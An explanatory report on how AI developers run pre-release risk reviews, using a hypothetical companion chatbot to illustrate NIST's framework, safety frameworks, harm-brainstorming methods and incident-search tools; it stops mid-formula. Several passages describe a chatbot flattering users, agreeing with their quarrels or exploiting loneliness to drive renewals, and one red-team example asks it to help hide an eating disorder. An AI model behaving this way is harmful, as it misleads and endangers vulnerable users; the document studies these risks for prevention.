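# How AI developers look for and reduce risks before release, and whether their safety promises survive commercial pressure

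## What a pre-release risk review is

Companies usually carry out a pre-release risk review before they release an AI model or a product that runs on one. They try to work out what harm the release could do, test for that harm, add safeguards and then decide whether to launch. The review may cover a language model that thousands of other firms will build on, or a single feature in a phone app.

Much of the vocabulary comes from older branches of safety engineering. A harm is damage to a person, a group or society that an AI system causes or helps to cause. A risk is a possible harm, judged by how likely it is and how bad it would be, though companies also use the word more loosely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards: ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people,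 and ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, which defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under ISO 31000, a missed launch date is also a risk, and a manager could weigh it against an injury to a user. A safety review needs the Guide 51 definition because it separates harm to people from business setbacks.

A mitigation is a change to the model, the product or the access to it that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Ziosi and colleagues exclude steps that only transfer or accept a risk. Insurance against lawsuits, for example, would protect the company without making its users any safer. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place, and the launch decision is, or should be, a judgement about that risk.

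### From proposal to launch

The steps are easier to follow with a hypothetical example. A company proposes a companion chatbot app for adults who want someone to talk to when they are lonely or anxious. The app uses a large language model, and users pay a monthly subscription.

The team begins by writing down what the companion is for, who will use it and how much risk the company will accept. Ziosi and colleagues call this stage risk planning, and their example of a safety goal is that no single failure should cause loss of life. The team states that the companion is for adults and does not replace a therapist. Even so, it has to acknowledge that some users will be under 18 or in crisis.

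The team then lists the harms the companion could cause. It might miss a hint that a user is thinking of suicide, or agree with a delusion. It might be such easy company that a user stops calling friends. Someone might steal the conversation logs, which would hold things that people have told nobody else. The list soon runs to dozens of entries, so the team ranks them by likelihood and severity.

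Suppose users hold a million conversations a week, one in 500 contains some sign of suicidal thinking, and the companion overlooks one sign in a hundred. That makes 2,000 such conversations a week and 20 misses. A miss could end in a death, so missed hints go near the top of the ranking even though almost every conversation goes well. The team can measure only the miss rate before launch, because the number of conversations and the share that contain a sign are guesses about people who have not yet signed up.

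To measure the miss rate, the team runs an evaluation, in which testers give the system a fixed set of cases and score its answers. The cases might be 1,000 conversations written by clinicians, each with a sign of suicidal thinking somewhere in it. The team also does red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail or cause harm. A red teamer might spend an evening befriending the companion and then ask it to help her hide an eating disorder from her parents. Google describes red teaming in its *Progress Report* (2026) as a search for unexpected problems that standard evaluations might miss, and reports that one of its red teams ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. Outside specialists can also help. Microsoft consulted more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries before it released Copilot Health, a service for health questions within its Copilot assistant.

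The team chooses mitigations based on the test results. It retrains the model on better responses to people in distress, adds a separate filter that detects signs of crisis and shows a helpline number, checks users' ages, and launches the app in one country before the rest. Google reports similar measures for its own products, including further training, safety filters outside the model, staged launches by language and region, and stricter protections for users under 18.

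The testers now run the evaluation again. Suppose the companion misses one case in 1,000, down from ten. The estimate falls from 20 misses a week to two, but a single miss in 1,000 trials is weak evidence. By the usual 95 per cent confidence interval, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.56 per cent, or eleven misses a week. That range is the best available estimate of the residual risk before release, and somebody with authority must decide whether to launch, delay, launch with restrictions or drop the product. No calculation can settle whether two misses a week is acceptable, or eleven. It may help to ask what the same people would do without the companion (some would talk to nobody, some to a general chatbot with no crisis filter), though a team that wants to launch can easily use that comparison to justify doing so.

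Developers continue to monitor a product after release. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, and draws on user feedback, usage logs and social media. Monitoring matters more for the companion than for most apps, because users may take months to become dependent on it, and a two-week test would not reveal that. The team then updates its list of harms with what it learns.

### The four NIST functions

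A widely used description of this cycle comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern** concerns the organisation itself: its policies, its training, and who answers for which decision.
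- **Map** means establishing what the system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** means testing for those risks and tracking them.
- **Manage** means acting on them, or, as Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) has it, establishing relevant and effective mitigations.

For the companion, the statement of purpose and the list of harms fall under "map", the 1,000 conversations and the red teaming under "measure", and the crisis filter under "manage". A rule that a named executive must sign off on the launch would fall under "govern", which applies at every stage.

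In *AI RMF Core* (2023), which details the framework's functions, NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence. It also places an initial go/no-go decision right after mapping, before measuring. At that point the company could still decide not to build a companion, having spent only a few weeks in meetings. NIST also asks teams to record the risks they cannot measure and to bring in assessors who did not build the system. The residual risk should not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to bear. Each organisation sets its own tolerance, so two companies could follow the framework exactly and reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

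Microsoft aligns its work with the four functions and adds a central check, before release, that teams have dealt with the risks appropriately. Google organized its 2025 report around the same functions, then switched in 2026 to its own seven-part scheme, with separate headings for areas including research and launch review. The activities under the new headings are much the same.

The framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the same four functions.

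### Product reviews and safety frameworks

The review of the companion is a product review, which covers the everyday harms that a particular product may do to its users and to others. Large developers also run a second kind of review for catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon or with an attack on a power grid. This review follows a safety framework, the company's published policy on catastrophic risks. The framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must take a stated action, and names the safeguards that each threshold requires. Safety frameworks apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

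At Google, applications go through central risk reviews and several specialised forums, while a forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers severe risks from those models, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme through which companies describe their safety practices, Google presents its safety framework as a complement to its existing practices. New models must also meet Google's ordinary content rules on matters such as self-harm and child safety, so the two tracks do not exactly match the division between products and models.

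A product reviewer asks what an app will do to its users, while someone applying a safety framework asks what anyone could do with the model, whatever its developer intended. Both kinds of review cover manipulation. A product review would deal with a companion app that exploits a subscriber's loneliness to get her to renew. Google's framework also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but it concerns a model's ability to manipulate people systematically and substantially, in ways that someone could misuse to cause harm on a severe scale. A companion app could harm many individual users while staying far below that threshold.

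The company behind the companion may well have no safety framework. If it rents its model from a frontier developer, the developer applies the framework, the companion's maker does the product review, and each relies on the other's work. Microsoft tries to handle this division internally with separate requirements for models, platforms and applications. The division is less settled between companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists among its governance concerns the open question of whether the firms that develop AI systems or the customers that buy them should be accountable.

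Safety frameworks took shape in 2023. Before hosting the AI Safety Summit that November, the UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies and issued a guide to what these might contain, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). The first item in the guide is "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each one, assesses the remaining risk, and prepares to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the mitigations are ready. The government wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, though it conceded that tests fixed in advance were unlikely to detect every risk reliably. None of this was compulsory. Some companies were already following parts of it, and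 Google has since said its own framework takes this approach. Companies also made related public promises at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### Commercial pressure, and three questions to keep apart

Commercial pressure is the influence of revenue, rivals, investors and deadlines on safety decisions. Suppose a rival launches a similar companion in March, and investors expect subscriber numbers by June. Suppose also that the crisis filter sometimes interrupts conversations that are not crises, and the users it interrupts cancel more often. All of this gives people inside the company reasons to want a lower risk estimate, a weaker filter or a quicker decision, though none of it changes how likely the companion is to overlook a suicidal user.

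Arguments over whether to trust companies with their own reviews often run together three questions: whether a practice exists, whether it works, and whether the company follows it when doing so costs money. NIST combines them when it asks that risk policies be "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". Each question needs its own evidence, because a company may follow a rule that doesn't work or abandon an effective one under financial pressure. Suppose the companion's maker requires a clinician to approve every change to the crisis filter. Anyone with a copy of the rule can confirm that it exists. To learn whether it works, someone would have to submit flawed changes and count how many the clinicians catch. To learn whether the company follows it, someone would have to find a time when a profitable update was ready before a clinician was available, and check whether the company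 waited.

The easiest evidence to find is that practices exist. Stanford HAI finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, although progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI itself. Google's 350 red-team exercises and Microsoft's 250 clinicians are also good evidence that people do the work. But nobody can tell from a count of exercises how many flaws the testers missed, or whether their findings changed any launch date.

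Ziosi and colleagues draw a related distinction between problems on which experts lack a scientific consensus and problems on which they agree but organisations implement the answer badly. The first kind calls for research. For example, if nobody knows how to measure emotional dependence on a chatbot before launch, even a more scrupulous company will not be able to do it. More research does not help when a company skipped a sound method that already exists. The company may have skipped it for reasons other than money, such as a shortage of staff or never having heard of the rule. Showing that commercial pressure was the cause requires evidence about the particular decision, such as who wanted the launch date and what they knew about the risk when they insisted on it.

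## Running a group session to list possible harms

A team can test only for harms that somebody has thought of. Teams usually list these harms through structured brainstorming, a group session that follows a set method for producing, sorting and acting on ideas. Most of the methods are older than today's AI products and come from advertising, corporate planning and futures studies. Most evidence on how well they work comes from psychology laboratories.

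### Before the session

Participants need a short description of the system. *The Futures Wheel* (Bengston, 2015) recommends a page or less of bullet points, with enough detail for a non-expert to follow. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) tells teams to write for someone who has a basic grasp of AI but has never heard of the system. The description should cover what the system does and how, who will use it, how those people manage today, and where it will launch. For the companion chatbot, the page would mention the monthly fee, the age limit and the memory that lets the app bring up last week's conversation. If the page doesn't mention that the company keeps logs, few participants will think of them being stolen.

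Microsoft also has teams list every use they can imagine, however outlandish, and sort the uses into three kinds. Intended uses are those the team designs and tests for. Unsupported uses are foreseeable, but the team has not designed for them. The rest are misuse. In Microsoft's example, a hospital system predicts how long patients will stay so that staff can allocate beds. If an insurer refuses to pay for any stay longer than predicted, that is an unsupported use. For the companion, unsupported uses would include use by a 15-year-old who lied about her age or by an adult who has stopped seeing her therapist. A man who opens his wife's account to read what she has written about him is misusing it.

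Groups should be small. For the workshops in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) recruited four to seven people per session, because smaller groups may think too narrowly and larger ones leave people waiting to speak. Bengston prefers groups of four to six, and several of them for robust results. A company with twenty volunteers should therefore split them into four groups of five.

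The people at each table should know different things. For the companion app, the group might include an engineer, a designer, a clinician, someone who answers customer complaints, and one or two potential users. At least one person at each table should have the authority to change the design.

Govers and colleagues allowed an hour and 45 minutes for a session. Microsoft advises holding at least one session each for listing uses, the people affected, and harms, so a full assessment takes several meetings. A facilitator asks the questions and keeps time, while somebody else writes each idea where everyone can see it. In *Let's play Singularity!*, a card game about AI governance from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, the scribe notes the main points, the actions to take, and who is responsible for each action.

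### Three stages

Govers and colleagues divide the work into ideation, convergence and then decision, an order they take from Alex Osborn, the American advertising executive who popularised brainstorming.

Ideation should produce a long, uncensored list. Osborn's best-known rule is that nobody criticises ideas while the group is still producing them. The list should include benefits, because a benefit often points to a risk. For example, people may come to depend on an AI companion that comforts them at three in the morning.

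During convergence, the group marks each entry as a benefit, a risk or neutral, puts related entries together and fills any gaps this reveals. The resulting list should be shorter and make sense to someone who missed the meeting. But the group can merge too much. It might put "misses a hint of suicide" and "helps a user hide an eating disorder" under "self-harm", although they need different tests and fixes.

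In the decision stage, the team should propose a mitigation for every risk and name a person to pursue it. Risks with no obvious mitigation stay on the list as open questions, each also assigned to a named person. The team can leave careful ranking until after the session.

### Why people should write before they talk

Osborn believed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this at Yale in *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?* (1958). They gave the same problems to twelve groups of four students and to 48 students who worked alone. They then combined the lists from the students who worked alone, four at a time, and removed duplicates. The combined lists had nearly twice as many ideas as the real groups produced.

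Psychologists call such a pool a nominal group. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that nominal groups did better in 18 of them. The four exceptions all used groups of two. Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments of their own to find out why nominal groups did better. To test whether people in groups were letting others do the work, they led some participants to expect that their personal output would be assessed, and others that only the group's would be. Personal assessment raised output, but most of the gap remained. People working alone produced fewer ideas when they expected to be judged, but fear of judgment did not hurt groups more than individuals, so it could not explain much of the gap.

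Groups that brainstorm aloud produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, mainly because only one person can speak at a time and the others forget or drop their ideas while they wait. This is called production blocking. Diehl and Stroebe showed its effect by putting people in separate rooms and letting some of them speak only when a light signalled that nobody else was talking. Those people produced roughly half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they wanted.

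None of this research concerned AI. One of the Yale problems was what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb. Blocking should still occur in a session on chatbot harms, because taking turns uses up time whatever the subject. The number of ideas is a less useful measure in such a session. A clinician who tells an engineer that suicidal people often joke about suicide may contribute more than ten extra entries would, and that exchange requires conversation. Fear of judgement is probably worse in a company than in a laboratory, because an employee who calls the product dangerous may risk a promotion. A sensible compromise is for everyone to write alone for ten minutes, after which the facilitator collects the notes without names and starts the discussion from them.

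### The Futures Wheel

Jerome Glenn invented the Futures Wheel in 1971, as a student, to trace the indirect consequences of a change. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) sets out the procedure. The leader writes a trend or event in the middle of a sheet and asks what follows from it, and the answers form the first ring. The leader then tells the group to forget the original trend or event and asks what follows from each answer, which produces the second ring, and repeats the question for the third. Bengston wants the group to finish each ring before starting the next, because following a single chain outwards encourages linear thinking. The leader also has to keep consequences that depend on an intermediate event out of the first ring.

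Suppose the companion team writes "Lonely adults talk to the companion every evening" in the centre. Part of its wheel might look like this:

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Users tell it things they have told nobody else | The company holds thousands of intimate conversations | A thief threatens to send a user's logs to her employer |
| It agrees with users about their quarrels | Users bring it every dispute with family and friends | A user cuts off her sister after weeks of hearing that she is right |
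| Users see less of other people | Friends stop inviting them | They have nobody else to talk to, so they use the companion more |
| Users describe symptoms to it | Some put off seeing a doctor | A treatable depression becomes severe |
| Users describe symptoms to it | Others practise what they will tell a doctor | They get treatment months earlier |

The third row leads back to the centre of the wheel. Glenn considers finding such feedback loops one of the method's strengths, and gives the example of new highways that bring more drivers, more congestion and then more highways. The last two rows contradict each other. Glenn thinks contradictions are also useful, because they may show where managers have a choice. Here, the designers control how the companion replies, which partly determines whether talking about symptoms delays treatment or speeds it up.

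Wheels grow quickly. Bengston describes one, on the ageing of northern forests in the United States, with five consequences in the first ring, 26 in the second and 122 in the third. At 30 seconds each, all 153 would take about 76 minutes. A team can save time by choosing a narrow topic for the centre or by preparing the first ring in advance.

The outer ring is also the least certain. If each step from the centre has a one in three chance of happening, a third-ring entry has a one in 27 chance. Glenn warns that groups may mistake the entries for forecasts, or correlation for causation. He describes a stricter version of the method that uses what Peter Wagschal called the "rule of unanimity", under which an entry goes on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. Wagschal's reason was that wheels soon lead to conclusions too speculative to be of much use. Bengston, however, wants groups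 to record even remote possibilities.

Bengston's approach is safer for listing harms, because a unanimity rule could let four engineers who have never met anyone with delusions overrule the one clinician who has. The group can address its doubts afterwards by scoring each entry for likelihood and desirability, as some versions of the method do. Bengston suggests comparing scores from different points of view, which for the companion could show whether the clinicians rated a harm as likely and the engineers did not.

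### From "mental health" to a risk an engineer can act on

Many sessions produce an entry that just reads "mental health". Govers and colleagues used exactly this example to show their participants what was too vague, and offered "sycophantic relationships with the companion" as specific enough. (Sycophancy, in a language model, is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them.) An engineer could make a start with that, but would have to guess which conversations to look at. The wheel supplies the missing detail, and the entry can then state who suffers the harm, what the system does, in what circumstances, and what happens next:

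*A user complains about the same relative several evenings in a row. The companion agrees each time, and the user breaks off contact with someone she relied on.*

The mitigation can be just as specific. From the third such conversation on, the companion stops endorsing a decision to cut somebody off and asks how the relative might describe the quarrel. The head of conversation design is responsible for the change. To check it, testers write 200 quarrels that each span a week and count how often the companion endorses cutting the relative off, both before and after the change. Testing single evenings would miss the problem because each reply may look harmless by itself.

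Being precise also makes it easier to see the flaw in this mitigation. If the relative is violent, a companion that asks the user to consider his side could help keep her in danger. The rule needs an exception for signs of abuse, and someone who works with abuse victims should review it.

Govers and colleagues also accepted mitigations that officials or users would carry out, such as regulation or users learning about the risks. A team preparing its own launch should be wary of these, since it doesn't control officials or users.

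### Empathy Mapping

Empathy Mapping starts with one affected person, whereas the Futures Wheel starts with a change and works outwards to people. The team records what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels, in that order. Govers and colleagues had each team do this for two people, one its members found easy to relate to and one they found hard to relate to. Afterwards, the team marks the good and bad entries, writes out the risks and proposes mitigations.

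The companion's developers might choose a 71-year-old widower. He sees an advertisement for the app in his newspaper. He says to his daughter that it is only a toy, but talks to it until two in the morning. He hears her say she is glad he has company. He thinks it would be rude to log off in the middle of a conversation. When his bank card expires and the companion stops answering, he feels that he has lost someone again. From that last entry, the developers learn that a failed payment can cut off a bereaved user overnight, a risk they did not find with the wheel. A grace period and an advance warning would reduce that risk.

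The method is good at finding harms of this kind, which depend on a person's circumstances at a particular time. Its results may also be more plausible. When Govers and colleagues had outside raters score risks for a companion chatbot, those from Empathy Mapping averaged 4.0 out of 5 for plausibility, compared with 3.7 for the wheel's first ring and 3.3 for its third. But there was only one team per condition, so the difference could be due to the people rather than the method.

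### The premortem

In a premortem, the team assumes the project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has been a disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes silently writing down reasons. They then take turns reading out one new reason at a time until the lists run out. Afterwards, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

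For the companion app, the leader might say, "It is a year after launch, and we have withdrawn the app. What happened?" One person might write that the crisis filter never worked in Spanish, and another that a price cut brought in thousands of teenagers. The exercise suits a team that has grown fond of its plan, because it asks everyone to voice doubts. Writing silently also avoids production blocking, in which people lose ideas while waiting for their turn to speak.

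*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which Klein cited in support of the method, tested how people explain events. The experiments varied separately whether an event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Certainty led to longer explanations with more concrete reasons, while the choice of past or future made little difference. The experiments did not measure whether the reasons were correct, so they do not support Klein's claim that prospective hindsight (imagining that an event has already happened) improved people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes correctly by 30 per cent. A facilitator can still use the result by saying "the launch has failed", which should work better than "the launch might fail".

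Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, tested the whole procedure by having 178 people evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Some did a premortem, while others used methods such as a general critique or a list of pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. This helps if a team is overconfident, as teams close to a launch often are, but people can also lose confidence in a good plan. Like a chatbot launch, a flu plan depends on how thousands of strangers will behave. However, the participants had no stake in the plan, and the study could not show whether the reasons they gave would have predicted a real failure.

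### Judgment Call and Microsoft's template

Microsoft built the card game Judgment Call for teams that would rather avoid an argument. According to UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, the players first choose a product and list the people who use it, those it affects indirectly and those who cannot use it. Each player then draws cards for a stakeholder, a star rating and one of Microsoft's principles, such as privacy or fairness, and writes a product review to match. In IoF2020's *Review Break Game Rules*, an adaptation for farming technology, three to eight people play for 60 to 90 minutes and shuffle the reviews before reading them aloud. Under those rules, a five-star review from a hacker means the system is easy to break into.

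A player of the companion version might draw "user's sister", one star and "privacy", and write: "I never signed up for this app, and it knows about my miscarriage." This review raises the privacy of people whom subscribers talk about, when the team had been thinking about the privacy of subscribers themselves. The cards make criticism easier because they set the rating for the player. After the game, somebody still has to go through the reviews and identify the risks they describe. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, an article introducing its toolkit for designers, adds that the game does not replace proper user research.

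Microsoft (2022) published its Responsible AI Impact Assessment template, a form for the whole exercise, with a guide. The team describes the system, lists the benefits and harms for each intended use, considers failures and misuse, sets out the system's data requirements, and then gathers all the harms into one table with ideas for mitigation. The guide has ten prompts for finding stakeholders, from end users to bystanders and malicious actors, which the team takes one at a time.

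In the hospital example, this led the team to separate emergency patients from patients with scheduled surgery, because the system's predictions would be less accurate for emergencies. The team could easily have missed that in an open discussion of "patients". The template is better for coverage and record-keeping than for thinking of new harms, so it works well for recording the results of a wheel or a premortem. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) still lists impact assessments among the company's ways of finding risks, alongside red teaming and customer feedback.

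### How sessions fail

Some sessions produce a list that would fit any product, such as bias, privacy, misuse and misinformation. The team can check for this by replacing "companion chatbot" with "bank chatbot" in the list. If every entry still makes sense, they have not yet considered the harms specific to a companion chatbot. The product description may have been vague or the central topic too broad, and a second session about one named user on one particular evening often helps.

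A specific list of harms can still cover only people like those who wrote it. Microsoft's guide tells teams to invite colleagues with different expertise, which is not the same as inviting people the system will affect. The warning sign is that everyone harmed on the list is a healthy adult who is good with computers. Judgment Call and Empathy Mapping can hide this problem because the notes seem to contain many people's views, even though the same five employees wrote them all.

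Microsoft's remedy is a separate exercise called a Community Jury, in which people affected by a technology question the product team and work with the team on solutions. A neutral moderator runs the discussion, and Microsoft recommends allowing at least an hour and a half to three hours. For the companion, the jury should include people who have been through a mental health crisis. A clinician should be present, and jurors should not have to talk about their own experience.

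Another failure is that the same risk appears in the next review months later with nothing done about it, usually because nobody was responsible for it. The summary table in Microsoft's template has columns for the harm, the relevant goal in the company's internal standard and initial ideas for mitigation, but none for a responsible person. Elsewhere on the form, the team names whoever oversees the whole system, but they may know nothing about a particular entry. A team that uses the template should add columns for a name and a date.

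Finally, the session may come too late. Microsoft requires reviewers to go through the completed assessment before development starts. Teams must update it at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. When a company holds its first session after the design is fixed, the mitigations tend to be additions that leave the design alone, such as a warning, a helpline link, or a new clause in the terms of service. Participants are unlikely to propose giving the companion a shorter memory, or ending the messages it sends when a user has been away for a day, because engineers have already built both features and the launch plan depends on them.

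## Using language models and past incidents to find missed risks

Even a session that goes well can miss harms, because the participants have limited knowledge and run out of ideas. They can fill some of the gaps by asking a language model to suggest risks and by checking the public record of AI systems that have already caused harm.

### An experiment with and without AI help

Govers and colleagues tested whether a language model helps groups list harms. They first ran five design workshops for 28 people. The first two groups worked without AI and then described the help they would have liked. Some wanted an extra team member that contributed ideas, so the researchers built one with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It ran in the sidebar of a shared digital whiteboard and posted an idea every five to seven minutes.

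The next three groups found the tool intrusive. Discussion stopped while everybody read the long notes, and one participant called it patronising, as if the team could not think freely. The researchers then rebuilt the tool so that it responded only when asked. A team could ask for a hint of three to five words about a neglected area, a complete risk or mitigation in a short sentence, or a list of related real incidents. It could also ask the tool to sort the team's notes into clusters.

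Ten test workshops followed, with 54 participants in total. Six of the workshops considered a companion chatbot for emotional support. They used three methods: the Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping and free-form brainstorming on a blank canvas. For each method, one team had the tool and one did not. The other four workshops considered a system that monitors kidney patients and helps to allocate transplants, and used only the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping. Five paid annotators then rated every entry.

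| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidney, with AI | Kidney, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| All entries | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Uniqueness of risks to this use (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
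| Effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

For the chatbot, teams with the tool wrote 48 per cent more entries, and the annotators rated their risks as more plausible and more severe, though no more original. For the kidney system, most differences in quality disappeared, but teams with the tool still listed risks more specific to the use and slightly more effective mitigations. The researchers think the results differed because a team needs some knowledge of its own to build on the model's suggestions, and most people know more about chatbots than about transplants. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the models of late 2026, so repeating the kidney workshops with a newer model could produce different results.

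The paper's text puts the gain for the kidney system at 22 per cent. The totals in its own table, 138 and 98, give about 41 per cent. The benefits row alone, 33 against 27, gives 22, so the text probably reports that row in place of the total. (The 48 per cent for the chatbot does match the totals.)

Neither percentage is good evidence about missed risks, because half of the extra chatbot entries were benefits. The number of chatbot risks rose from 80 to 96, or about five more per team. In the kidney workshops, the number of risks rose from 42 to 46, but the teams with the tool had 14 people in total and the teams without it had 11. That works out to 3.3 risks per person with the tool and 3.8 without it, although people tend to contribute less in larger groups anyway. The clearest gain was in mitigations for the kidney system, which doubled.

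Teams mostly turned to the tool when they were stuck or nearly out of time, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. Teams readily used the clustering feature, and several people valued the real incidents, such as cases of romance fraud involving relationship chatbots. They were warier of the tool's ideas. One participant worried that these would steer the group away from ideas it might otherwise have had, and another said that the tool taught people not to think. The risks that people wrote themselves tended to be more systemic and longer-term, while the tool's tended to concern what the model could or could not do.

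### How far to trust the results

Each condition had only one team, so there were just three matched pairs of teams for the chatbot and two for the kidney system. If the tool made no difference, the team that had it would still write the longer list by chance in all three chatbot pairs one time in eight, and in both kidney pairs one time in four. The hundreds of ratings behind each average do not solve this problem, because they all rate the output of the same few teams.

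The annotators came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Govers and colleagues call them experts, but selected them for using AI at least three times a week and working in law or AI engineering. Such people can tell whether a risk sounds plausible, but it would take a transplant doctor to judge whether a kidney allocation system would really fail that way. The annotators also scored one entry at a time, so their ratings can't show which risks a whole list missed, which is what a team most needs to know before a launch.

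The case for structured methods is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that they had a clear advantage over free-form brainstorming in the chatbot workshops, and the study dropped the free-form condition for the kidney system. Chatbot risks from Empathy Mapping scored higher for plausibility than free-form risks, but those from all three rings of the Futures Wheel scored below the free-form score of 3.72. The Futures Wheel risks scored about a tenth of a point higher than free-form risks for severity.

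Chatbot teams with the tool also felt less anxious afterwards (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5), more confident in assessing risks and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. The researchers count these as improvements, but they could be drawbacks for a team about to launch, since a premortem is useful partly because it lowers confidence in the plan. One participant felt more confident because they thought developers were trying hard to reduce the risks, but trying hard doesn't show that the developers had succeeded.

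### Records of past incidents

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database covers cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). AIAAIC, a manually edited collection, also includes controversies, and the OECD's monitor groups news stories about incidents and hazards. A team can read the cases involving products like its own and ask whether the same thing could happen with its own.

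Romance fraud is a useful case to check the companion app against. Suppose that in a past incident, strangers created chatbot characters that asked users for money. Strangers couldn't do that here, because the app has only one character and the company controls it. But someone who stole the conversation logs would know whom a widower misses and how he likes to be spoken to, and could then approach him by email. The team had already listed stolen logs as a blackmail risk. The past incident shows that they could also be used for romance fraud, which gives the team a reason to delete old conversations.

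The databases have large gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that they rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that harms that build up slowly, such as dependency and subtle persuasion, rarely produce an event that anyone reports. Both are among the main worries about a companion chatbot. A search could therefore return many privacy breaches and very few reports of lonely users who stopped calling their friends, and the team should not conclude that the second harm is rare.

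Scientific papers can fill some of the gaps. *LITMUS* (2026) tested a system that pairs each function of a product with a type of risk and searches the literature for evidence on whether the risk applies. It worked well for well-documented risks but poorly for those with little research. If an unusual product already has users somewhere, their complaints and support tickets may be a better source.

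### Tools that search the record

The first tools of this kind relied more on language models than on records of past incidents. AHA! (2023) used language models and crowdworkers to generate short examples of how an AI system's failures might harm different groups of people. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) added real cases. Its tool appears beside the window where a developer writes instructions for a model. It shows news reports from the AI Incident Database that resemble those instructions, along with a branching diagram of possible uses, the people affected and the harms to them.

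The Farsight study tested 42 people at Google who build prototypes with language models. Participants first listed possible harms from an email summariser on their own. They then looked for harms from a different product using Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser on their own. Compared with their first lists, people who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. Those who had used the written guide listed about as many as before. This result is useful because it measures what people learned, without the tool's help. The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly, but the raters hardly agreed on either (their kappa scores, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, were 0.14 and 0.09), so the study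 could easily have missed a change in quality. Participants rated the incident panel below the tool's other features. Some found the cases irrelevant, and others did not want to stop and read news articles.

RiskRAG (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that drafts a risk report for a particular model from 649 incidents and from model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. Only 14 per cent of some 450,000 cards had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were copies, which left 2,672 usable cards. The tool finds the cards and incidents most similar to the new model, and GPT-4o rewrites their contents as short descriptions of risks and mitigations. In a test with 50 developers, 74 per cent preferred RiskRAG's reports to ordinary model cards. The tool ranks risks higher if they have already caused harm, which is sensible for known problems but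 pushes down harms that are new or unreported.

### How RiskLens chooses incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) focuses on deciding which past failures are relevant to a new product. It uses 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. A user enters a product description, and GPT-4o assigns the product one category for each of eight features, such as the technology it uses and the people it serves. RiskLens then scores every incident and shows the top five. For each one, a language model writes an explanation, a scenario of how something similar could happen in the new product, and possible mitigations. RiskLens also shows ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which the user can change.

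The score for an incident is:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

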